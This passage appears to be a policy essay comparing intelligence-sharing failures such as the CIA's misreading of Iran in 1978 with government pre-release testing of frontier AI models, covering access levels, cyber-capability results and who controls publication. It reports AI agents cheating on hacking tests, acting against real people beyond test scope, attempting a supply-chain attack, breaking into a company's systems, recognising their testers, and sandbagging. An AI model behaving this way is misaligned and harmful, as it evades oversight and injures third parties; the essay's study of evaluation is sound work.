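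The Shah's regime began to lose control in 1978, and he left Iran in January 1979. By then Robert Bowie, who ran the CIA's analysis branch, had asked the political scientist Robert Jervis to find out why its analysts had not seen the danger. Jervis and a CIA analyst wrote *Analysis of Performance on Iran's Domestic Crisis* (Devlin and Jervis, 1979), which covers mid-1977 to early November 1978.

The analysts knew little about the religious opposition. Ayatollah Khomeini, the exiled cleric who would lead the revolution, lost a son in October 1977. American officials did not find out until February 1978, and they learned only in May that Khomeini blamed the regime for the death.

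In January 1978 a newspaper attack on Khomeini set off riots in the religious city of Qom. The *Washington Post* correctly reported the cause within days. Official reporting from Iran took about two and a half weeks to do so, and CIA publications still attributed the unrest to anger about land reform and a 1936 ban on the veil. This made the protesters look like reactionaries whom students and the middle class would never join. Many students did join them, some because Khomeini was the Shah's most effective opponent and others because they shared his complaints about corruption, inequality and American influence.

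Devlin and Jervis considered what analysts would have gained from more contact with the opposition. Analysts could have compared the size of a demonstration with what its organisers had expected, and so judged whether a quiet week meant that the movement was weakening or only that nobody had planned a march. They might also have learned how the organisers kept in touch with their followers, how well the factions were cooperating, and what the religious leaders wanted.

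But the opposition's leaders could not have told them how many Iranians would follow. The violence in Tabriz in February 1978 surprised the National Front, the main secular opposition group, as much as everyone else. Devlin and Jervis thought wide contact with ordinary Iranians would have been more valuable still. American consulates outside Tehran were generally more pessimistic about the Shah than the embassy, possibly because their staff dealt with all sorts of people every day. The embassy noted that the consul in Tabriz was alarmed, but explained that it did not share this alarm.

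### How much did SAVAK matter?

Many people, the Congressional Research Service among them, have blamed the failure at least partly on American reliance on the Shah's security service, SAVAK, which is usually said to have told the Americans what suited the Shah. Bowie himself believed something like this. In 1984 an official wrote to the CIA's director, in a memo the agency later released, that people involved in relations with Iran had convinced him that the CIA's long ties with SAVAK had heavily influenced American views and intelligence.

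Jervis disputes this in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), writing that almost none of the reports he read on Iranian politics and the opposition came from SAVAK. He suspects that the CIA and SAVAK mostly discussed Iran's communist party. SAVAK was collecting a great deal of information on the protests but did not share it. The CIA therefore had very little information, and never warned its readers how much it was missing.

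What survives of SAVAK's opinions also fits poorly with the usual account, in which SAVAK tried to reassure the Americans. According to the notes to a House intelligence subcommittee's report, reproduced in the Center for Israel Education's *U.S. House Report on Iran Intelligence, November 1978*, a State Department daily summary warned officials that spring that SAVAK officers feared increasingly violent confrontations would threaten the government.

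The subcommittee's staff had written their report before Jervis finished his, and they put much of the blame on policymakers. UPI's *Pointing the Finger* (1979) reported their finding that the administration was so set in its attitude to the Shah that it had little interest in news of his opponents. "Until recently, you couldn't give away intelligence on Iran," one analyst told them. The staff also thought that this attitude had discouraged the agencies from collecting such news.

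Jervis agrees about the lack of interest, writing that policymakers paid no attention to intelligence on Iran until the autumn of 1978, and that the Camp David talks between Israel and Egypt then distracted them. The CIA had only two political analysts on Iran. Balzer (2019), in *Policy, Perception, and Misperception*, goes further than either, arguing that by September 1978 the reporting was good enough to make an open-minded government reconsider its support for the Shah, but that the White House never reconsidered it.

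Jervis disagrees with the House staff about whether deference to the Shah kept the Americans ignorant. He allows that the need to stay on good terms with the Shah and SAVAK may have discouraged them from investigating the opposition. But he found no sign that the CIA had argued for investigating it, or complained that the restrictions were keeping it from information it needed. Almost no Americans in Iran spoke good Persian, so most would have been cut off from ordinary Iranians whatever the Shah allowed. Iran's domestic politics was not on the priority list for the CIA's collectors, who were more concerned with the listening sites, communism and attacks on Americans.

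The cassettes support his view. Khomeini's recorded sermons circulated freely in Iran, and the CIA's leading analyst told the station where in the Tehran bazaar it might find them, but the analysts received only one. Buying a few tapes in a market would hardly have endangered the listening sites, so fear of the Shah is a poor explanation for not buying them, and it is more likely that nobody thought they mattered.

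Jervis also points out that most journalists, and diplomats from countries less closely tied to the Shah, had less to lose but were just as slow to foresee his fall. Within the US government, the State Department's intelligence bureau was closer to policy than the CIA but more doubtful about the Shah's chances. If loyalty to the alliance had distorted the analysis, one would expect the bureau to have been less doubtful than the CIA.

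That is persuasive about the analysts, but less so about the people who decided what to collect. Bowie had told Jervis to concentrate on how well the analysts used the information they had, and to look less closely at why they had so little, so Jervis could only guess at what passed between the CIA and SAVAK. We can't tell from the files whether nobody complained about the restrictions because officials didn't care about the opposition or because they knew it was no use asking.

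Jervis cut criticism from his own report without being asked. The CIA's analysts expected the Shah to crush the protests if they became serious. They never pointed out that the American embassy was urging him to go on liberalising, because analysts were not supposed to comment on American policy. When Jervis asked them about it, they were startled and said they had not noticed. His first draft had several pages on this problem, but he cut most of them because he expected the report to leak and did not want to give President Carter's critics more ammunition. Some of the CIA officials who reviewed the report then criticised it for neglecting the political context. Jervis was not trying to keep a source, but outsiders know about the cut only because he described it some 30 years later.

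The clearest fault in the Iranian case is that the CIA did not tell its readers that it had almost no information on the religious opposition and that its confidence in the Shah rested largely on assumption. Its analysts could have disclosed this even though they could not force SAVAK to share what it knew or quickly find Persian speakers for the embassy. Instead, an August 1978 study quoted by Balzer stated that Iran was "not in a revolutionary or even a 'prerevolutionary' situation".

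### Deferring to Israel in 1973

Five years earlier, American analysts had plenty of information about a coming war but gave too much weight to Israel's opinion of it. In the autumn of 1973, Egypt and Syria massed troops near territory Israel had held since 1967. Israeli military intelligence believed that Egypt would not attack until it had the aircraft and missiles to strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt, so it took the Egyptian build-up for an exercise.

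The Israelis knew the Arab armies well and would suffer most from a mistake, so the Americans found their calm reassuring. The State Department's intelligence bureau had warned in May that war by the autumn was more likely than not, but had backed away from this warning by the end of September. The attack on 6 October surprised both countries. Later that month Ray Cline, the bureau's director, told Henry Kissinger that the Israelis had brainwashed themselves and then the Americans.

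There is little sign that Cline's analysts were afraid of offending Israel. They seem to have treated Israel's judgement as a second opinion, when it was largely a single theory about what Egypt would do. Such dependence is harder to notice than the kind the Shah imposed, because it can arise without anyone forbidding anything.

### Who can afford to refuse?

A country that supplies intelligence can quickly use a partner's dependence as leverage, as the United States did with Ukraine in March 2025. On 28 February President Trump and Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, quarrelled in front of the cameras at the White House. Within a week the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, confirmed that the United States had paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine. Ukrainian forces had relied on American intelligence to choose targets and for early warning of Russian missiles. Accounts differ on how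 much of the warning data stopped. The United States resumed sharing on 11 March, when Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire.

Originator control extended the pause to other countries. British newspapers reported that Washington had told Britain to stop passing on American material previously cleared for Ukraine. France's defence minister, Sébastien Lecornu, said that his country would go on supplying its own intelligence and that things were more complicated for the British. Britain received far more intelligence from the Americans than France did, so it had less that it could freely share.

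Ukraine's services had given the CIA valuable information about Russia, and in principle Ukraine could have retaliated by withholding it. But the CIA could manage for a week without Ukrainian reports much more easily than Ukrainian air defences could manage without American ones.

Later that year two US allies held back information of their own. In October the heads of the two Dutch intelligence services told the newspaper *de Volkskrant* that they had become more careful about what they shared with the Americans, and sometimes withheld information. They worried that the Americans might use intelligence for political ends or to violate human rights. In November CNN reported that Britain had stopped sharing intelligence about suspected drug-smuggling boats in the Caribbean. The US military had been sinking such boats and killing the people on board, and British officials believed the attacks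 were illegal. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, dismissed the story as false, and the British government declined to discuss intelligence matters.

If the reports are right, both countries limited what they sent on only a narrow set of subjects, and did not give up what they received. Britain kept exchanging signals intelligence with the Americans on almost everything else, and the two systems are so closely linked that Washington could not easily punish Britain without losing coverage itself. Byman similarly writes that the United States relies on Australia for signals intelligence in Australia's part of the world instead of duplicating the effort.

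A weaker partner can refuse too if it has something the stronger one badly wants. When the Trump administration suspended security aid to Pakistan in January 2018, Pakistan ended its cooperation on counterterrorism intelligence in response, according to the Congressional Research Service. Pakistan had already lost the aid, so it had less to lose than a month earlier. A former CIA director said the United States has also cut off intelligence services that abused prisoners, but he did not name them.

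The political scientist James Walsh has built a theory of hierarchy on inequalities of this kind, but the size of the two states is only part of the explanation. It also matters how soon losing the partner would hurt and whether anyone else could replace what it provided. Ukraine would have felt the loss within hours and had no quick replacement. The Dutch and the British could hold back particular reports for months, but even they avoided a public confrontation. The Dutch chiefs gave no examples and said that relations with their American counterparts were still good, and the British let unnamed sources explain what they had done.

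## How much can government testers check for themselves?

A developer, like a partner service, controls what it shares. It decides whether to give government testers a model at all, which version to give them and how long they may use it. But it gives them the model itself, and they can learn far more from that than the CIA could from German summaries of what Curveball had said.

### What developers supply

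CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, announced its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that CAISI has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Both agreements continue under updated memoranda of understanding, according to a spokesperson cited in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. In May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

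By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. That total seems to include tests done after release, so the number of pre-deployment tests is probably smaller. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

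In classified testing, developers also depend on the government, because they cannot check a test that draws on government secrets. President Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directs security agencies to build a secret test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then choose to give the government such a model, on terms that protect their secrets, for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

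The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. The tests assess only models' hacking abilities, as Stanciuc noted in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration has declined to release key documents even after a freedom-of-information lawsuit, so outsiders cannot compare the tests' terms with those of CAISI's agreements.

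Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, told Parliament in July 2026 that AISI had pre-deployment access to recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, eWeek reported. Some developers have supplied more than a nearly finished model. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic said in 2025 it had given government researchers systems at several stages of development, non-public configurations and data on its classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous material). The law firm Burges Salmon says OpenAI gave AISI "helpful-only" variants, which do not refuse requests, and let it read the written reasoning of the system that monitors for misuse.

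AISI cannot count on developers sharing their models before release. In 2026 Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI's pre-release testing, and for a time the Trump administration asked American developers not to give AISI early access to new models, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026).

### Three levels of access

Specialists sort a tester's access to a model into three levels, according to how much of its inner workings the tester can see. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines the levels roughly as follows. The weights in the last row are the numbers a model acquires in training, which determine how it responds.

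| Access | What the tester can do | What this can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send the model requests and read its answers, sometimes with its written reasoning | That the model can perform a task, or that some trick gets past its safeguards |
| Grey-box | Also see some of the model's internal values, such as the probability it gave to each possible next word | The same things with less random error, and how close the model came to an answer it did not give |
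| White-box | Examine the whole model, including its weights, and train it further | Whether more training brings out abilities that questions alone do not, and what happens inside the model as it answers |

Black-box access is more useful than the name suggests, especially with a helpful-only model, which lacks the usual safeguards. If an ordinary model refuses to explain how to grow a dangerous microbe, the tester can't tell whether it lacks the knowledge or is withholding it. The tester can find out by asking a helpful-only version. But the tester still needs the version with safeguards to check whether they work.

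The AI Security Institute (AISI) has called its access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models "in-depth", and mentioned non-public tools and details of safeguards. Under Charnock and colleagues' definitions, a tester who questions a helpful-only model and reads its reasoning still has only black-box access, however much the developer explains. None of the above descriptions of AISI's access mentions model weights.

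Researchers disagree about what grey-box access includes. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, use the same three levels but put fine-tuning, which means training a model further on chosen examples, at the grey-box level. Charnock and colleagues put it at the white-box level. A developer that promised grey-box access could therefore mean access with or without fine-tuning. A tester who cannot fine-tune a model may miss abilities that a thief with a stolen copy could bring out.

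Hurel and colleagues wrote for RUSI, a British defence research institute, with support from Google, about private testers rather than government ones. They found no agreement on the minimum access a tester needs. They also take developers' security fears seriously, and the fears have some basis. Even the probabilities that come with grey-box access can let an outsider work out parts of a model's design, and a tester who works with several companies might carry one company's secrets to another. Both groups of researchers think controlled interfaces and strict rules on who sees what can greatly reduce these risks.

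Testers can do little in a few days, whatever their level of access. AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and Charnock and colleagues write that outside testers still typically get days rather than weeks. With more time, testers could design tests for the particular model, repeat them, and find out whether a poor result came from the model or from a fault in the test.

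### Testing the model itself

The biggest difference from intelligence liaison is that a tester can run experiments. It can give a model the same task ten times, and the model can start each attempt with no memory of the last. The tester can then change one condition, such as the safeguards or the time allowed, and see what difference it makes. It can also give the same task to other companies' models. The CIA could do nothing like this with Curveball, who had four years to rehearse before a CIA officer questioned him.

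Experiments can also produce results that the developer can check. CAISI found two new weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. Under certain conditions, they let an attacker remotely control a user's session and impersonate the user. CAISI combined ordinary software flaws with a method of hijacking the agent, and its attack worked about half the time. OpenAI released fixes within one business day, according to Burges Salmon. AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in the safeguards on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI could try the attacks itself, so it did not need to trust either tester's judgement.

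Experiments carry a danger that reading a partner's reports does not. In 2026, AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations during a routine hacking test.

### What testers still take on trust

An experiment shows what a model does under test. It reveals much less about how the developer made the model or what the company does with it:

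- Developers do not tell AISI how they train their models, as The Star reported. If the training data included a test's solutions, a high score might show memory rather than skill, and a tester who cannot see the data has trouble ruling this out.
- A company's staff may use a model for months before the public hears of it, with different tools and fewer restrictions. Testers have seen a little of this. CAISI has examined unreleased models, and in July 2026 AISI described its attempts to defeat the internal systems with which companies monitor their own AI. But both depended on the companies' cooperation.
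- Developers run many more tests than outsiders do. Testers often cannot verify what a company tells them about its results or its safeguards, according to Charnock and colleagues.
- A tester who reaches a model only through the developer's servers must take the developer's word for which version is answering, and must trust that the public will get the same one.

Testers can partly check the last of these by repeating their tests after release, but Charnock and colleagues point out that a public model's safeguards and usage limits can hide its capabilities. The product may also include more than the model, because a company can give the same model new tools, passwords or internet access. eWeek notes that any British law on testing would have to specify whether it covered the model alone or the whole agent.

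Even an honest developer cannot guarantee that a model behaves under test as it does elsewhere. In April 2026 AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, inside a sealed test environment. Despite AISI's precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. This shows that an agent can find out who is testing it, but not that it would behave differently as a result. AISI has also compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test.

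Models can also distort results upward by cheating, since a model that finds an unintended shortcut to the answer may score higher than its skill warrants. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability.

### Three attempts out of ten

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but kept it from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit flaws in networks around the world. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after the announcement, The Star reported.

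The main test was "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company's computer network. It has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking complete control of it, and AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and was the first model to finish it at all. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It did not finish a second exercise, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial machinery. But it got stuck in the ordinary office systems it had to cross first, so the failure provides little evidence about whether it can attack machinery.

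A month later AISI tested a newer version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10.

One completed attack in ten attempts is enough to show that a model can complete it under those conditions, assuming it did not cheat. Ten failures are weaker evidence that it can't, because a model that succeeds once in every ten tries on average would still fail ten times in a row about a third of the time. A failure can also come from a bug in the test, or from instructions that keep the model from performing at its best. AISI has warned that success rates alone hide both problems, and it increasingly reads the record of what a model did as well as counting its successes.

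Ten attempts are too few to measure how often a model succeeds. If a model succeeds three times in ten, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If it succeeds six times, the rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. Even if both versions had a true rate of 45%, their scores would have differed by at least three about a quarter of the time by chance. AISI would have needed roughly 40 attempts with each version to have a good chance of telling a true rate of 30% from one of 60%.

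The newer version is probably better. Besides those two scores, it was the first model to finish "Cooling Tower", and it did well on other organisations' tests. AISI and Irregular, a company that tests AI security, had already cautioned in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) that they had too few samples to estimate success rates precisely.

For some purposes the exact success rate hardly matters. An attacker who can retry freely needs only one success, and ten independent attempts with a 30% chance each would produce at least one about 97% of the time. In a real company, though, a failed attempt might alert someone. AISI's exercise had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the model began with access to the network. AISI wrote in the post reporting its results that it could not say for sure whether the model could attack a well-defended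 system. The 2002 American estimate on Iraq carried no comparable warning about Curveball.

### Were the tests equal?

AISI gave both versions of Mythos Preview ten attempts at "The Last Ones", with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Tokens are the word fragments a model reads and writes, so this limit restricts how much computing it can use. The test conditions were therefore similar, although AISI did not say in its May post whether it had also used the same surrounding software.

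Comparisons with older models were less equal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three others had only five attempts each with the full 100 million tokens, and the two oldest models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, never had more than 10 million. AISI later found that no model could finish the exercise on less than 30 million, so those two had no realistic chance of finishing. Epoch AI, a research group, found in its review of the public evidence on Mythos that GPT-4o had stopped making progress well before its limit, so the limit probably made little difference to that model.

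The choice of model version mattered more. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes an early internal version of Mythos Preview from a much stronger one that Anthropic's partners received on 7 April, and attributes AISI's May results to the stronger one. If that is right, AISI's first findings, which security experts cited widely, described a weaker model than the one partners had already been using for six days.

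The gap also confused the public debate. Some commentators thought Anthropic had exaggerated, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on several tests. Epoch AI found that they were right about the early version. But when Epoch combined about 15 sets of hacking tests, it estimated that the April version was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was only two or three months ahead.

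There is no sign that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone. Testing before release has to begin with whatever version exists at the time, and Anthropic supplied the newer one afterwards. But AISI could not have discovered the difference without getting the newer version from Anthropic, no matter how carefully it tested the older one. AISI concluded that later versions of the same model can significantly change its estimates.

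### How low budgets hide ability

A tester also has to decide how much computing a model may use before the test stops. Until late 2025 this limit seldom mattered much, because most models soon got stuck and extra computing only raised the cost. Newer models make better use of extra computing. In joint work in March 2026, AISI and Irregular found that models solved about 8% of AISI's hacking tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the limit added roughly the same amount to the success rate, so further gains became steadily more expensive.

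In July AISI warned that fixed computing budgets can systematically understate what the newest models can do. AISI's *More compute, more capability* argues that if a model's score is still rising when the tester stops the run, the score is only a lower bound on the model's ability. The longest and hardest tasks need the most computing, so a small budget cuts them off first, and they are often the ones that matter most for security.

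AISI measured how the token limit affects a model's "time horizon", defined here as the length of task, in hours of a human expert's work, that the model completes 80% of the time. For the strongest models, it was about 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. Progress over the past year also looked about 60% faster at the higher limit. A government that relied on figures from the lower limit would therefore underestimate both the models' abilities and how fast they were improving.

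AISI had itself used the low limit for its estimate, published in May, that time horizons were doubling every few months. It disclosed this at the time. It used the limit to keep results comparable with those of older models, and because without it the newest models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a time horizon. Even with the limit, Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks every time. The tests had become too easy, and raising the limit would not fix that. AISI is building harder tests with active defences.

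More computing does not improve results on every test. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model had stopped improving within its usual computing budget. AISI found the largest gains on tasks where a model can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying an attack. The warning therefore applies much more to hacking than to some other risks that governments test for.

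A low token budget is mostly the tester's own choice, unlike a missing training record or an outdated version. Raising it isn't always expensive. At 50 million tokens, an average run in AISI's March study cost about $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. The expense comes from repeating long runs across many tasks enough times to get a reliable success rate. That also takes time, and the developer decides how much time testers get before a model's release.

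## Who decides what government testers may publish?

Someone must decide how much of the test results to publish, in whose words and when. In intelligence liaison, originator control gives the equivalent decision to the supplier of the information. The British government's published agreements with three developers do not settle who decides.

### What the British agreements leave out

AISI belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which signed a memorandum of understanding with each of the three companies in 2025. The memoranda deal mostly with economic plans, such as using AI in public services, and only briefly with AISI.

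DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), signed in February, says the two sides will continue a "research collaboration" on what AI systems can do and the security risks they pose. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), from July, mentions a possible "new technical information sharing programme" with AISI. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), published in December, runs for 36 months and contains the most concrete promise, an offer to give AISI "priority technical access" to the company's frontier models.

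None of the three has a term on who may publish AISI's findings, whether the developer may read a draft, or which test results are confidential. The Google DeepMind memorandum has a clause on handling data, but it concerns privacy law.

All three memoranda are voluntary and not legally binding, and all are "without prejudice to" binding agreements, which leaves room for separate contracts. Such contracts probably exist, since few developers would hand over an unreleased model without a promise of confidentiality. If so, the terms that most affect what testers may publish are in documents that the government did not publish with the memoranda.

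This would be normal for the industry. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write that developers who give outsiders access to non-public information usually do so under individually negotiated contracts, which the public rarely sees. They add that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the resulting assessments.

Google DeepMind has said a little more about publication than appears in its memorandum. In *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, two of its staff, Isaac and Larter (2025), promised "joint reports and publications" with AISI. Both sides must agree on the wording of a joint report. That suits the research Isaac and Larter describe, such as how to monitor a model's reasoning, but it would be an odd way to publish a test of the company's own product.

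In the United States, some terms are secret, including those in the unreleased documents on the voluntary testing framework. CAISI has separate agreements with individual developers, and one of those developers has described how it treats findings from outside testers, including CAISI.

### OpenAI's terms for outside testers

The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, asked developers how they work with outside testers. OpenAI named the American and British institutes among its testers, along with private organisations such as METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. It gave these terms:

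- Anyone who independently tests a model after its release may publish without OpenAI's approval.
- Results from the period before release fall under a non-disclosure agreement, and testers need approval to publish them.
- In the system card, the document a developer issues with a model, OpenAI prints excerpts that it has agreed with the tester or written itself. OpenAI has "the final say" on the content.
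- In some cases OpenAI writes its own summary of the findings, and it shows testers any summary it plans to publish.

The form let companies list different terms for different testers, but OpenAI did not specify which terms applied to the two governments. As of November, OpenAI still had the final say over system cards, according to a later version from the Future of Life Institute.

OpenAI did not choose the option to promise that it would reproduce an independent report without cuts. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI, now Z.ai, chose that option but also one that allows cuts, and it declined to name its testers. xAI answered that it had commissioned no outside tests before release.

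OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives more detail and reproduces extracts from the company's contracts with private assessors. OpenAI lists its work with CAISI and AISI separately, so the governments may have better terms. But the extracts show what terms a developer asks for when it can.

Under one contract extract, assessors may use their findings in non-commercial research if OpenAI approves the text in writing before they publish. OpenAI's confidential information includes its unreleased models, everything those models produce, and whatever the assessor discovers by using them. Another extract also treats the contract's terms as confidential, so an assessor bound by it could not publish the contract to show readers how much freedom the assessor had.

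A model counts as unreleased if the public does not have that version when the assessor wants to publish, so launching a model ends part of the secrecy. But developers don't release helpful-only versions, so findings from those stay confidential after the launch. Under a third extract, most of the restrictions end after two years, except those on trade secrets, but by then the model would be several generations old.

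### How this compares with originator control

OpenAI's assessors must ask the company before publishing, much as readers of an ORCON report must ask its supplier before copying from it. The ORCON marking protects what the supplier wrote, but OpenAI's contract also covers the assessors' own findings.

Every finding also concerns the developer's own product. The closest intelligence parallel is the dispute over the seven paragraphs about Binyam Mohamed, because the Americans wanted to keep their own conduct secret. British judges made the final decision. OpenAI's extracts also allow an assessor to disclose what a law or court requires, provided the assessor tries to limit the disclosure and lets OpenAI take part in the proceedings.

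The comparison with intelligence liaison is weakest once a model is on sale. A partner's informant stays hidden, whereas anyone can test a public model, and OpenAI accepts that testers may then publish freely. But testers can't use the public model to repeat tests that needed a helpful-only version.

### Four routes to the public

A finding can reach the public, or fail to, by four main routes.

| Route | Who chooses the words | Who chooses the date |
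|---|---|---|
| The tester's own report | The tester, subject to any right of review that the developer has | The tester, normally after the developer has announced the model |
| The system card | The developer, sometimes in agreement with the tester | The developer, when it launches the model |
| An aggregate report that names no models | The tester | The tester, who need not wait for any particular launch |
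| A private briefing | The tester | The tester, but the public may never hear of it |

AISI's report on Claude Mythos Preview took the first route. The public could not use the model at the time, so OpenAI's contracts would class it as unreleased. AISI can evidently still publish detailed results on such a model, including an attack that succeeded. The memorandum does not cover matters such as whether Anthropic read a draft or could have insisted on changes.

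A system card gives the developer much more control. OpenAI gave both governments early versions of its o3 model and the final candidates for release. The American institute tested the model's abilities in hacking and biology. The British institute tested its abilities in hacking, chemistry and biology, its ability to act on its own, and an early version of its safeguards. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it reports testers' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", which leaves OpenAI to judge what is relevant.

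A reader can check a developer's summary only if the tester also publishes. METR published its own report on GPT-5 after OpenAI had reviewed it for confidentiality and accuracy.

Aggregate reports avoid much of this bargaining, because no company has to defend its own product. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving anonymous aggregate results to policymakers and standards bodies. These reports can show that safeguards across the industry often fail in the same way, but a hospital or a bank can't use them to decide which product to avoid, and they put little pressure on the company with the worst result.

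Private briefings are the fastest way to get a problem fixed, as OpenAI's quick repair of the ChatGPT Agent flaws suggests. They are also the only way to share findings from classified tests, unless officials declassify the findings.

### Two accounts of one test

According to OpenAI, AISI told it on 3 August 2026 that something had gone wrong in a routine hacking test that began on 25 July. Models from OpenAI and "another lab" had gone "beyond the scope of testing in some cases". OpenAI then published its own account, which made the private notice public.

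AISI described what appears to be the same test more bluntly, reporting sustained, unsanctioned action against real people. On 23 October it published another post, naming Anthropic's model Mythos 5 and examining why it had attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on).

A reader who saw only OpenAI's opening description would have thought the episode fairly minor. OpenAI may have preferred mild language, but the two companies' models may also have behaved differently, and AISI's harsher words may apply mainly to Anthropic's. Either way, AISI was able to publish an unflattering finding about a named model from a company it depends on for access, nearly three months after the test began.

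### Which secrets are legitimate?

Some secrecy protects the public. If CAISI had published its attack on ChatGPT Agent before OpenAI fixed the flaws, criminals could have used it. A report on biological risks should not include the instructions a model gave. Companies also have real trade secrets. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives reasons for withholding some safety information: malicious actors could use it, or it is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training.

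But a company can give the same reasons when it only wants to avoid embarrassment. One useful check is whether the secrecy covers more, or lasts longer, than the reason requires. An unfixed flaw justifies silence until the company fixes it, or for a reasonable time if the company is slow. A dangerous recipe may have to stay secret permanently, but a tester can still report that the model supplied one.

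Trade secrets are harder to judge. A person familiar with past dealings with the companies told Reuters that the information an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk can overlap with what developers regard as crucial intellectual property. Training data is an obvious example, because it is commercially valuable but testers need it to rule out memorised answers. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that such overlaps can lead to arguments and redactions.

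A third party who has read the full text can assess whether redactions are justified. METR (2026) reviewed five redactions in an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had labelled four of them as protecting intellectual property. METR found these labels broadly fair, although one of the four passages was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. Anthropic had attributed the fifth redaction to public safety, and METR thought operational security was also part of the reason. METR judged that publishing the passages would have some downside for Anthropic and wouldn't greatly improve the public's understanding of the risk, but it had a reservation about some of the information in one of them.

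That is reassuring about one report, but readers could have worked out little of it themselves, because a black bar looks the same whatever it covers.

Changes of tone deserve more suspicion than missing facts, because a company is unlikely to need milder wording to protect a trade secret. In August 2026 METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, published an investigation of OpenAI agents that had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) reports that OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators also acknowledged changing its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after OpenAI commented on it. They said they had left out nothing relevant to their conclusions, apart from exclusions they had marked.

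OpenAI's comments may have made the report fairer, because the company knew its own systems and the investigators had spent only six days on site. But readers can't compare the versions from before and after the comments, the way they could with Lord Neuberger's paragraph on MI5.

A tester that doesn't publish both versions of a report can still disclose that the text changed. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, want evaluators to say whether any redaction is material to their conclusions. AISI and CAISI could add two sentences to each report saying whether the developer saw a draft and whether its comments changed any finding. Without such a note, the public seldom has enough information to know whether anyone softened or withheld a negative result, as Brundage and colleagues point out.

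### The dispute over embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. He said they should have the right to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman made a similar promise about access to OpenAI, and the company said assessors should have "editorial independence".

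On 13 October Reuters reported, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that embedded staff could take secrets to their rivals. The two sides had discussed having company employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring evaluators from working at more than one company at the same time.

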